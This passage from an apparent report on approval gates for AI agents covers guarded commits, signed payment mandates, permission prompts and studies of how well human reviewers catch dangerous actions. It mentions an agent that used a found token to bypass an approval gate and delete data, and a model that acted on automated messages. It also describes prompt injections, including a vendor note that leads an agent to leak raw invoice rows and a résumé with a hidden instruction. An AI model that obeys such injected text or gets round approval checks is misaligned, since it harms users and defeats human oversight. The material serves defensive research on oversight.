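Bindschaedler and colleagues' guarded commit turns this standard into a check that software performs just before an irreversible action. It depends on credential confinement, which means that the gate holds the key or token that authorizes an action and the agent can't access it. For a code merge, a small program called the commit adapter holds the GitHub token, so the agent can ask the adapter to merge but can't merge anything itself.

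A company can confine the credential in several ways. It can issue a short-lived token that works for only one change and give it only to the adapter. It can block the agent's network access to GitHub's merge function, so that requests have to go through a proxy that checks for approval. Or it can use a sandbox to hide the credential from the agent's tools. If the agent can find a working token somewhere else, as the agent at PocketOS did, it can bypass the approval gate.

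The second component is a ledger, a record to which the system can add entries but whose existing entries it can't change. For a merge, the process runs as follows:

1. **Fix the rules.** Software outside the agent notes which version of the approval policy applies and what the ledger contains at that moment.
2. **Check the plan.** A validator confirms that every planned route to the merge includes the right kind of approval.
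3. **Show the evidence.** The reviewer sees the changed lines, the test output, the results of automated code analysis and the project's policies. The system saves this bundle.
4. **Record the decision.** The reviewer approves, edits or rejects the change. The ledger entry includes the decision, the reviewer's identity, the evidence and a hash of the code. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different one.
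5. **Check again and merge.** The adapter compares the ledger entry with the merge that the agent has requested.

In that last step, the adapter merges the code only if four conditions hold:

- **Coverage.** The route that the workflow actually took was in the plan and included the required approval.
- **Policy.** The reviewer decided under the policy version and ledger state from step 1.
- **Identity.** The code has the same hash as the code in the ledger entry.
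- **Reuse.** If the decision came from an earlier approval or an automatic rule, it passes further tests, such as whether the earlier reviewer's credentials are still valid.

Suppose an agent changes a company's invoicing code, and the hash of the new version begins with 7c1e. A reviewer approves it at 2:00. At 2:10 the agent corrects a misspelled comment, and the hash now begins with b940. The approval covers only the 7c1e version, so the adapter blocks the merge.

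Blocking a harmless edit can be annoying, but the adapter cannot tell a spelling correction from a new line that charges customers twice. Blocking both keeps the adapter simple. If the reviewer wants to correct the spelling herself, the system applies her edit first and then records hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and only the result can go through.

The policy condition has a gap because the adapter judges the approval by the policy that applied when the process began. If the security team tightens the policy at 2:05, the merge can still go ahead under the old one. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, describe a system that cancels an approval when a relevant fact, piece of evidence, policy or authority changes, and checks again just before the action runs. Their guarantee assumes that the system is notified of each relevant change,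 and they don't claim that the design works better than others that check at that moment.

#### Two routes to the merge

The coverage condition is easiest to see in a small example. Suppose a workflow has two routes:

- Ordinary change → tests → maintainer's approval → merge
- Urgent fix → tests → merge

The validator examines the planned routes, finds that an urgent fix can reach the merge without approval, and rejects the plan. A check of the log would miss this flaw if nobody has needed an urgent fix yet, because every merge in the log will have an approval.

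One remedy is to put a single approval after the routes join, just before the merge, so that no route can avoid it (in graph theory, the approval "dominates" the merge). The other is to give each route its own approval, perhaps from a maintainer for ordinary changes and from the engineer on call for urgent ones. The adapter must then also check which route the workflow took, because a maintainer's approval wouldn't cover an urgent fix. It relies on the workflow software's record for this, not on the agent's own report.

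Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the validator on 999 artificial plans, some sound and some with a deliberate fault. The faulty plans lacked an approval, had the wrong kind, or had one that covered only some of the routes. The validator accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. The result is good evidence that the algorithm works on the faults it was built for. It doesn't show whether an agent could get around a real gate, because the test involved neither an agent nor a credential.

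#### Replaying real decisions

The researchers also replayed 271,035 public records of human review. Of these, 236,532 were for machine translations of Wikipedia articles, 33,056 were for code changes written by agents, and 1,447 came from people using an AI writing assistant. In each of the 252,386 cases where the data included the finished item, the system reproduced the item's hash, so an auditor could recover what the decision was about.

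They then estimated how many reviews a company could skip by reusing earlier decisions, and by adding automatic rules. "Disagreement" is the share of all decisions in which the shortcut would have differed from the person:

| Type of review | Skipped with reuse | Disagreement | Skipped with reuse and rules | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Translations | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
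| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | 27.6% | 72.0% | 27.6% |

Reusing approvals saved almost nothing for code, because the same change rarely comes up twice. It looks more useful for translations, but the system compared only the source text and the language pair, so an approval could carry over to a different translation of the same passage. The identity condition is supposed to prevent exactly this for new approvals.

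The rule for code skipped review when a change touched only documentation, and people had rarely objected to such changes. The rule for translations skipped review for short passages from low-risk sources that passed some automatic checks. In about 63% of the additional cases it skipped, the person had decided differently. A rule that overrides the reviewer's choice that often is a poor substitute for the reviewer, although the figure isn't an error rate, since many of those edits may have been matters of taste. The ledger made the problem easy to trace because each entry names the rule behind the decision.

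Bindschaedler and colleagues did not compare their design with an approval system that a company uses, so we don't know whether it would prevent more harm than GitHub's existing protections. They also assume that the adapter, the ledger and the other trusted components behave as specified, and they leave out actions that need several people's approval.

### Where the gate sits

An approval gate can be in the agent's harness, at the service that carries out the action, or, for purchases, in the payment system:

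| Location | Example | What it can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | A coding agent's permission prompt | Any tool call that passes through the harness | The agent may have another route to the same effect |
| Service | A protected branch on GitHub | Any merge into that branch, whichever tool requests it | A sufficiently powerful credential may be able to change the protection |
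| Payment system | A signed mandate | A purchase that doesn't match what the user authorized | It covers only payments that use the system |

The harness is the easiest place to put a gate, and the only one of the three that can cover everything from file edits to emails. But according to Bindschaedler and colleagues, the permission prompts in Claude Code and Cursor leave no approval record that a later component could check. GitHub's branch protection ties an approval to the state of the code, but not to the evidence the reviewer saw or the version of the policy.

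A gate at the service doesn't depend on how the agent is set up. If Railway had held the PocketOS deletion until the owner confirmed it, Cursor's mode wouldn't have mattered. But each service has to build its own gate, and users can't add one where the service doesn't offer it.

#### Signed mandates for payments

Online payment systems generally assume that a person has clicked "buy". The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to replace that assumption with something the seller and the payment companies can check. In April 2026, Google contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards.

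Under the current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent needs two mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what it may do. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these items. A payment mandate shows the companies handling the payment that the agent may pay for them. When the user is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists the items and the price.
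2. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen that no language model controls, shows the purchase to the user, who approves it, for example with a fingerprint.
3. The trusted surface signs both mandates. Each is tied to a hash of the merchant's checkout.
4. The provider of the user's payment details verifies the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The merchant verifies the checkout mandate, and its payment processor confirms that the token is for this checkout.

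If the price changes after the user approves, the hash changes too and the mandates no longer match, as with the code whose spelling was corrected. The specification requires ordinary deterministic code to do all this checking and treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker.

The user can also authorize a purchase in advance. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The user signs an "open" mandate containing the conditions. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it uses its own key to sign a "closed" mandate for that purchase. The merchant and payment companies then check the purchase against the conditions. In another example, the user wants one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. A basket with both pairs of shoes fails the check, and so does one without the socks.

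No person reviews the final purchase here, so the protection depends on how well the conditions were set. If a user lists two concert dates as acceptable but has forgotten a prior engagement on one of them, the agent can validly buy tickets for the wrong night. The merchant can ask the user to approve the purchase if it can't tell whether a condition is met, but it would have no reason to ask here because the date is on the user's list.

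An agent could also use an open mandate more than once. The specification forbids the agent to present it for another purchase unless the first was rejected, but this rule relies on the agent, the one participant that the specification treats as untrusted. A merchant sees only its own sale and may not notice a second one elsewhere, although the company that issues the payment tokens might.

Budgets make this harder still. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a consumer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. The first three purchases stay within the limit and the fourth exceeds it, even though the card is valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong. Somebody has to keep a running total across merchants. EMVCo (2026), which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has proposed shared "Intent Services" that payment companies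 could consult for this purpose. It published the proposal in September as a draft for comment, so a working gate is still some way off.

### Frequent prompts or opaque review

Most people who use agents today see approval gates as prompts in an app. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 research proposals and open-source systems with five commercial agents on how far each lets individual users decide what an agent may do. The commercial agents are Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex.

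Of the 21 proposals reviewed, twelve reduced the effort of setting permissions, eleven expressed the rules in a formally precise way, and twelve enforced them without leaving the decision to a language model. None fully achieved all three. Five combined low effort with predictable enforcement, which suggests that users needn't always give up one to get the other.

The commercial agents tended toward one of two extremes. Some repeatedly asked the user for approval. ChatGPT's chat mode, for example, required it for every action that came under a permission, and the researchers found no way to give it in advance. Others usually had a language model review actions in the user's place, with little explanation of what it would allow. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, the researchers found no permissions to set.

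The clearest problem was in the Claude chatbot, which offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected for creating email drafts, Claude created a draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the system had marked the call as not requiring approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. A user who chooses "Needs approval" will reasonably expect to be asked, even though an unsent draft does little harm and many people who had requested one would be glad to skip the prompt. The only way to prevent the automatic decision was to block the tool entirely.

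Codex handled this better. Its automatic review was a visible setting that was off by default, though turning it on applied it to every tool in the session. These observations come from a few test tasks on products that change often, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how these products work now. The trend toward automatic review has continued, however. In April, Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. By August, automatic review was the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans.

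### When nobody answers

A gate also needs a rule for what happens when no one responds. If an agent requests approval for a payment after the finance manager has gone home, a request with no time limit may wait indefinitely and hold up everything that depends on it. AWS recommends setting a deadline, then passing the request to a second reviewer or a manager, and finally falling back on a safe outcome, typically blocking the action.

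Most irreversible actions should be blocked by default when no reviewer responds, because otherwise a reviewer's absence would count as approval. A guarded commit blocks by default because the adapter does nothing without a valid record. It would also have stopped GPT-6 Astra from going ahead based on automated messages, because those messages wouldn't have produced a ledger entry from an authorized reviewer.

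When waiting does more harm, as with stolen cards, a bank could decide beforehand that the agent may freeze a card if nobody answers within five minutes. Bindschaedler and colleagues allow decisions to come from automatic rules like this, as long as the policy states which cases the rule covers and how to reverse its effects. A freeze suits such a rule because the bank can lift it the next morning.

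Approvals should also expire, because the person who gave one may no longer want the action. AP2 recommends that an open mandate last only as long as the agent needs for its task. The sample mandate in its documentation expires after an hour, but a user waiting for shoes to go on sale may need one that lasts for weeks.

The same problem arises with the "always allow" button. AWS advises limiting each standing approval to a specific command, form of arguments or resource, and letting people revoke it. For riskier operations, it advises either disallowing standing approvals or asking people to reconfirm them regularly. Michael and Roesner found that Claude Cowork gave users no way to revoke access to a folder during a session. A new session started without that access, but if the user returned to the old session, the agent still had it.

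## How well people judge what they are asked to approve

An approval gate prevents harm only if the person answering it refuses harmful requests. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026, it also published an experiment on how often people refuse them.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not in their own code, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

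The automated reviewer in auto mode judged the same commands. The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 (13.6%) and the reviewer caught 937 (89.0%). The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the reviewer had allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
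| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the harmful commands, or 89.6%. Adding the person would have raised the share stopped by only 0.6 percentage points.

This is partly because the testers caught few commands overall. But they also did worse on the commands that the reviewer missed, where they could have helped most. They blocked 5.2% of those, compared with 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked. If their catches had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would probably have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, but they stopped six. Presumably some commands look harmless to both the testers and the reviewer.

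The calculation assumes people would answer the same way with a reviewer working alongside them. They might relax because something else is checking, or read more carefully if the reviewer passed them only a few requests. The experiment didn't test either arrangement.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many requests. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized where the dangerous prompt appeared. If the vendor didn't, the later group may have included more people who clicked quickly.

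Fatigue can't be the main explanation, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five in six dangerous commands. Asking less often might stop the catch rate from falling to 5%, but the initial rate of 17% is already poor.

### Habit and automation bias

Researchers found much the same behavior long before AI agents. In 2010 Böhme and Köpsell ran a field experiment on consent dialogs, the boxes that ask a user to agree before continuing. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that people accept a dialog by habit if it resembles familiar boilerplate. It also cites a 2012 study of Android phones, in which few users noticed or understood the permissions an app requested at installation. A large 2013 study of browser warnings was more encouraging, finding that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly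 on its design.

A second problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and check it too little. Unlike fatigue, it can affect the first request. It may partly explain why testers did so badly early in their sessions, though the experiment can't separate it from haste or from not understanding the command. Another concern is loss of skill. Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in when something fails.

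*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warnings help people notice that an agent has been compromised. The 303 participants did realistic jobs with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one job, a résumé contained a hidden instruction for the hiring agent to favor that candidate. Of the participants who saw a single notice about risks at the start, 8.6% noticed anything odd. The share was 20.0% with a reminder beside every reply and 25.0% with an alert that halted work when the agent's output was suspicious.

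The alert helped most where checking was easy. In a web search task, 50% of participants who saw the alert noticed a problem, compared with 9.8% of those who saw the notice. In a travel-planning task, where participants had to work through an itinerary to check it, the figures were 15% and 7.9%. Participants with technical expertise did no better than the others. Some of those who missed the attack trusted the agent more afterward, because they took the warnings as a sign of a careful system.

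These percentages call for caution, partly because Li and colleagues give the three groups as roughly 100 people each in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. They also measured whether people noticed something, which is easier than identifying the attack and stopping it. And this kind of alert only works if another part of the system has already flagged the output as suspicious.

### How far the 13.6% carries over

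Anthropic sells the automated reviewer that won the comparison, and it published the result to justify making that reviewer the default. The comparison also omits the false block rate, the share of harmless actions that each side blocked. The catch rate is not enough without it, because a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands.

The testers had no stake in the code, either. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read a prompt than someone paid to get through a session. However, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which would normally make people more careful. The experiment also covered only one type of prompt, a request to run a command, so its result may not hold for payments or emails, where a person may understand the request much better.

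An independent experiment suggests it doesn't. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the user's goals and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages. Each prompt described the action in plain language, with the recipient or the amount.

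In Yan's study, participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Blocking 59.6% is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, but the tasks differed in several ways. Yan's participants could understand every prompt, and they were supposed to refuse more than a third of the actions, so refusing was a normal part of the task. Anthropic's testers saw only one bad command, among prompts that were presumably routine.

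Some of the approvals in Yan's study may not have been mistakes. Of the 34 people who judged every action, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, and only seven let it post publicly that the user was traveling. They seem to have weighed how each action would affect them. A person may welcome an action they didn't request, but the study counts approving it as a failure to block.

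In a second group, a model allowed eight of the necessary actions itself and people decided the other ten. They blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, so having fewer prompts did not help. The session lasted only about 11 minutes, though, so fatigue had little time to develop. A third group set standing rules beforehand and blocked only about 40%. All three groups reported a high sense of control, so feeling in control is poor evidence that the arrangement protects the user.

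### Approval rates in ordinary use

In real use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone doesn't show it.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten of them are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses those ten and approves 99%. A reviewer who refuses 30 at random without reading any approves 97%, and will usually let all ten harmful requests through. A careless reviewer can therefore have a lower approval rate than a careful one, and telling them apart requires knowing which requests each refused.

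Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Part of the gap must exist because a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted, whereas most individual commands are probably fine. But the 39% rejection rate shows that people don't approve everything an agent proposes. A plan is in ordinary language, it comes before the work starts, and judging it mostly requires knowing what one wants.

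Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. The usual reasons for interrupting an agent were that it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer had asked (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because an agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be chance. A developer may read every changed line and still miss that a command they approve uploads the project, because the upload doesn't appear in the code.

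Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed, did look more closely at requests to run destructive commands or read secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. But careful people may also do both, and all of these data are self-reported.

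People's settings are clearer evidence that they want fewer prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules let any Python or Node program run, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Repeated approval is not reliable evidence of what users prefer. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, warn that it may reflect fatigue. A product that learned to stop asking because of such approvals would be relying on decisions users made without paying attention.

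Both habits turn up in reports of actual damage. User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports of mishandled files that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever that script contains, and the user can't judge the risk from the prompt, however carefully they read it.

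Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded them for harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This confirms that serious harm gets past human approval in real work too. The comparison between the two modes is weak because users chose their own mode and the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions.

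### Checking that finds nothing

People can also review carefully and learn nothing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python a series of small programming tasks to do with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants knew the tests covered only basic functions.

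Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code was right at four or five out of five. They did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, so idleness wasn't the cause. But in 23 cases the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. The checking produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those the participant didn't see what the evidence meant.

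One task was to calculate a member's balance from charges, refunds and cancellations, and the agent's code ignored refunds. A test with a canceled charge would pass, while a test with a charge and an equal refund would fail, since the balance should be zero. The second test takes no more work than the first, but the person has to consider that the code might mishandle refunds.

A visible failure made people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task in which the tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is only weak evidence of how quickly vigilance fades.

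Better displays don't necessarily solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the 12 completed attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those six users noticed.

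In the second study, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the steps behind it seemed reasonable. They caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the two displays, so the gap only suggests that the list works better. That is plausible, though, because a flowchart would show that the agent looked up prices but might not show that it had guessed one.

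For the third study, the researchers built an interface around requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence. With it, people who correctly spotted an error took 230 seconds on average, down from 271. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference that could be due to chance in so small a study. When people wrongly accepted an answer, their confidence was higher with the new interface (4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6), perhaps because a list of green check marks reassures people whether or not the marks are right.

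Both teams studied people reviewing finished work, not approving actions in advance. A person at an approval prompt usually has less time and less to look at, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

### When the request looks harmless

Even an attentive person may see no reason to refuse a harmful request. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user has an agent check supplier invoices and report the results to an outside auditor, who may see "summary totals only". One vendor's note contains a prompt injection, which leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is unremarkable.

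A reviewer can see a local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, in the request itself. Recognizing a cumulative violation requires relating the request to earlier steps, as when a secret leaks across several harmless-looking answers.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact action that will run, along with the combined effect of that action and the relevant earlier steps. In the invoice case, it states that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. The screen links this statement to the recorded events it is based on, and the user decides whether the combined effect breaks the restriction.

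They compared it with three simpler screens. Each of the 80 volunteers used one screen and judged six harmful and six harmless requests, which gives 120 of each kind per screen:

| Screen | What it shows | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The tool call's actual arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
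| Full log | The arguments, the user's restriction and all earlier events in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | The same facts as the log, organized around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The ledger only reorganized the facts in the log, and it is unclear whether that helped further. After statistical adjustment, harmful approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When violations depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either screen. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files.

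#### The monitor behind the screen

The ledger needs software that knows where report.csv came from. A recorder captures the agent's actual tool calls, without relying on the agent's account of them, and a monitor keeps a list of ancestors for every file. If the agent writes a new file z′ after reading inputs z₁ to zₖ, the new file inherits all of their ancestors:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

L(z) is the set of sources that z may derive from. The rule is deliberately cautious, since the agent may have read a file without copying anything from it. A file of correct totals also has the raw rows as ancestors, so the monitor must check how the agent derived the file as well as what it read. The monitor then returns "allowed", "violation", or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

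The same monitor can act as a gate that blocks violations and unknowns without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tried this with two small open models. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of attacked runs in which a harmful action took effect fell from 43.3% (52 of 120) to 5.0% (6 of 120). With Qwen3-8B, the number of such runs fell from 58 to 7. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

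The gate depends heavily on its records. The monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations when it had all its records, but only 16 without the accumulated history. When the researchers removed part of the event record, it detected 51. It also blocked whatever it couldn't trace, so the agent finished only 76.7% of its legitimate tasks. Real tools may not supply complete records, so the 5.0% is closer to a best case.

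No person took part in that test, but the result still depended on a human decision. The monitor could stop report.csv only because the user had asked for "summary totals only". The user set that limit at the start, when it was easy to do, and the software did the tedious work of identifying which later action would violate it.

### When a person's approval is informative

An approval is evidence that an action is safe only if people approve harmful requests much less often than harmless ones. Suppose that 1% of requests are harmful, or 100 in 10,000. At the rates in the ledger study, people using the ordinary prompt would approve 55 harmful requests and 9,075 harmless ones, so 0.60% of the requests they approved would be harmful. With the ledger, 0.28% of approved requests would be harmful.

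The result is much worse for Anthropic's testers, who approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. If they approved 97% of harmless ones, a guess based on how real users behave, 0.89% of the approved requests would be harmful. After 50 prompts that share would be 0.98%, almost the same as with no review.

Although the ledger has the better figure, people using it would also refuse about 1,400 of 9,900 harmless requests, compared with 825 for the ordinary prompt. People would be unlikely to tolerate that for long. Half of the requests in that study were harmful, which gave participants reason to be suspicious. If only one in a hundred were harmful, participants would probably relax, refuse fewer harmless requests and miss more harmful ones. Hossain and colleagues also say that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare.

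Even so, the studies agree fairly well on when human review is useful. People need to see what the action will do and how it relates to what they asked for, since a command or a file name often conveys neither. Salerno and colleagues would also show them whether the effect can be reversed. Reviewers also need a quick check that the action could pass or fail, such as whether the charge has an equal refund. A long log that somebody could in theory read does not give them one.

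The question should also be one that the person can answer. Wang and colleagues argue that people remain necessary because some decisions depend on context that the user never wrote down and that no model can supply, however capable. One example is whether to tell the public about a trip. Judging whether a shell command will delete the wrong folder usually doesn't require such context, and software that can inspect the folder will often do it better than a person.

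Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, despite the catch rate of 13.6%. An engineer who looks at one planned change to a system they know, with its effects written out, is much better placed to judge it than a tester on their fifty-first prompt. A company can use Anthropic's method to check whether this is true of its own reviewers, by occasionally replacing a routine request with a harmless imitation of a dangerous one and counting how many of these its staff refuse.

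## How often an agent should ask

A company that knows how often its reviewers refuse dangerous requests can estimate whether an approval prompt prevents enough harm, on average, to justify the time reviewers spend on it.

### A rule for one action

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a storage volume, and the harness can either run the call or ask a person first. Six quantities matter:

- **p** is the probability that the action is harmful.
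- **L** is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead.
- **d** is the reviewer's catch rate.
- **c** is the cost of the review, mostly the reviewer's time and the delay.
- **f** is the false block rate.
- **v** is the cost of blocking a harmless action.

Without a review, the expected loss is p·L. With one, a harmful action still gets through with probability 1 − d, so the expected loss falls to p·(1 − d)·L. The review therefore prevents a loss of p·d·L on average. It costs c every time, and it also blocks some harmless actions, at an average cost of (1 − p)·f·v. Asking pays when

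p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·v

Suppose, for illustration, that the deletion has a 0.2% chance of being harmful and that a harmful deletion would cost $50,000. The expected loss is then $100. Review is worth $17 if the reviewer catches 17% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, and $5 if the reviewer catches 5%, as they did after 50 or more prompts.

Suppose the review takes three minutes and the reviewer's time costs $80 an hour, which comes to $4. The reviewer also blocks 1% of harmless actions at a cost of $200 each, which adds about $2. The total cost is $6, so the same gate gains $11 early in the session and loses $1 after many prompts. If the catch rate were 59.6%, as it was for people who saw plain-language prompts in Yan's study, the review would be worth about $60. Making the request easier to judge can therefore matter much more than saving a minute of the reviewer's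 time.

### Acting, asking or refusing

The rule compares asking with going ahead, but the harness can also refuse. In 1999, Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out a three-way choice for software that offers help unasked. The example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and could open the calendar or draft an appointment. LookOut estimated the probability g that the user wanted this. The expected utility of going ahead was

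eu(act) = g·u(act, wanted) + (1 − g)·u(act, unwanted)

with similar sums for asking and for doing nothing. Asking is usually a little worse than doing the right thing unprompted and much better than doing the wrong thing. It therefore has the highest expected utility in the middle of the range, where the program is unsure. That gives two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting.

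An approval gate can use thresholds in the same way. With the illustrative numbers and a 17% catch rate, expected loss is lowest if the gate allows the deletion when its chance of being harmful is below about 0.07%, asks between 0.07% and 0.47%, and blocks it above that. With a 5% catch rate, asking is worthwhile only between about 0.24% and 0.41%, because a reviewer who rarely catches harmful deletions adds little to simply allowing or blocking them.

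Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted interruption is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else. LookOut therefore waited before making its offer, and waited longer after long messages, because measurements showed that people took longer to read those before turning to their calendars. If the user ignored the question, LookOut withdrew it. An agent's harness could likewise hold a routine approval request until the user reaches a natural break, as long as the action can wait.

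People who run several agents have to divide their attention among them. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that lack information and can search for it, ask for it or do other work. They prove that ranking the questions by considering each agent separately can't give the best order, since answering one question delays the others. An agent with other work to do may do better to ask early, because it can keep working while it waits. It can also withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

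In 864 simulated cases, a method that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. But the simulated person always answered correctly, no matter how many questions they had already been asked.

### How trivial prompts weaken important ones

For real people, the number of earlier questions matters. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people who get used to a harmless notification carry the habit over to a security warning they have never seen. In the experiment, 600 paid participants sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, they had to click away a notification about their score. After either the first or the fifteenth picture, a browser security warning appeared instead.

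One warning, a request to see the user's location, looked much like the score notification. About 25% of people clicked through it when it came first, compared with 46% when it came fifteenth. For a similar-looking request to install a browser extension, the share rose from about 25% to 39%, though the evidence for this is weaker. The share did not detectably increase for two messages that looked different. People also did not respond faster to a picture of a yellow duck when it came fifteenth, which suggests that habit rather than tiredness caused the increases.

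A later paper, also called *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports three more experiments and finds that changing how a warning looks or how people respond to it reduces the effect. A request to delete a database should therefore look different from a request to read a file, and could require the user to type the database's name.

Trivial prompts may also lead people to catch a smaller share of harmful requests, by making those requests rarer among the ones they see. In experiments on visual search, such as looking for weapons in images of baggage, people miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only how common the targets were has raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40%. This happened mostly because people became less willing to report a target, not because they became worse at telling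 targets from other things.

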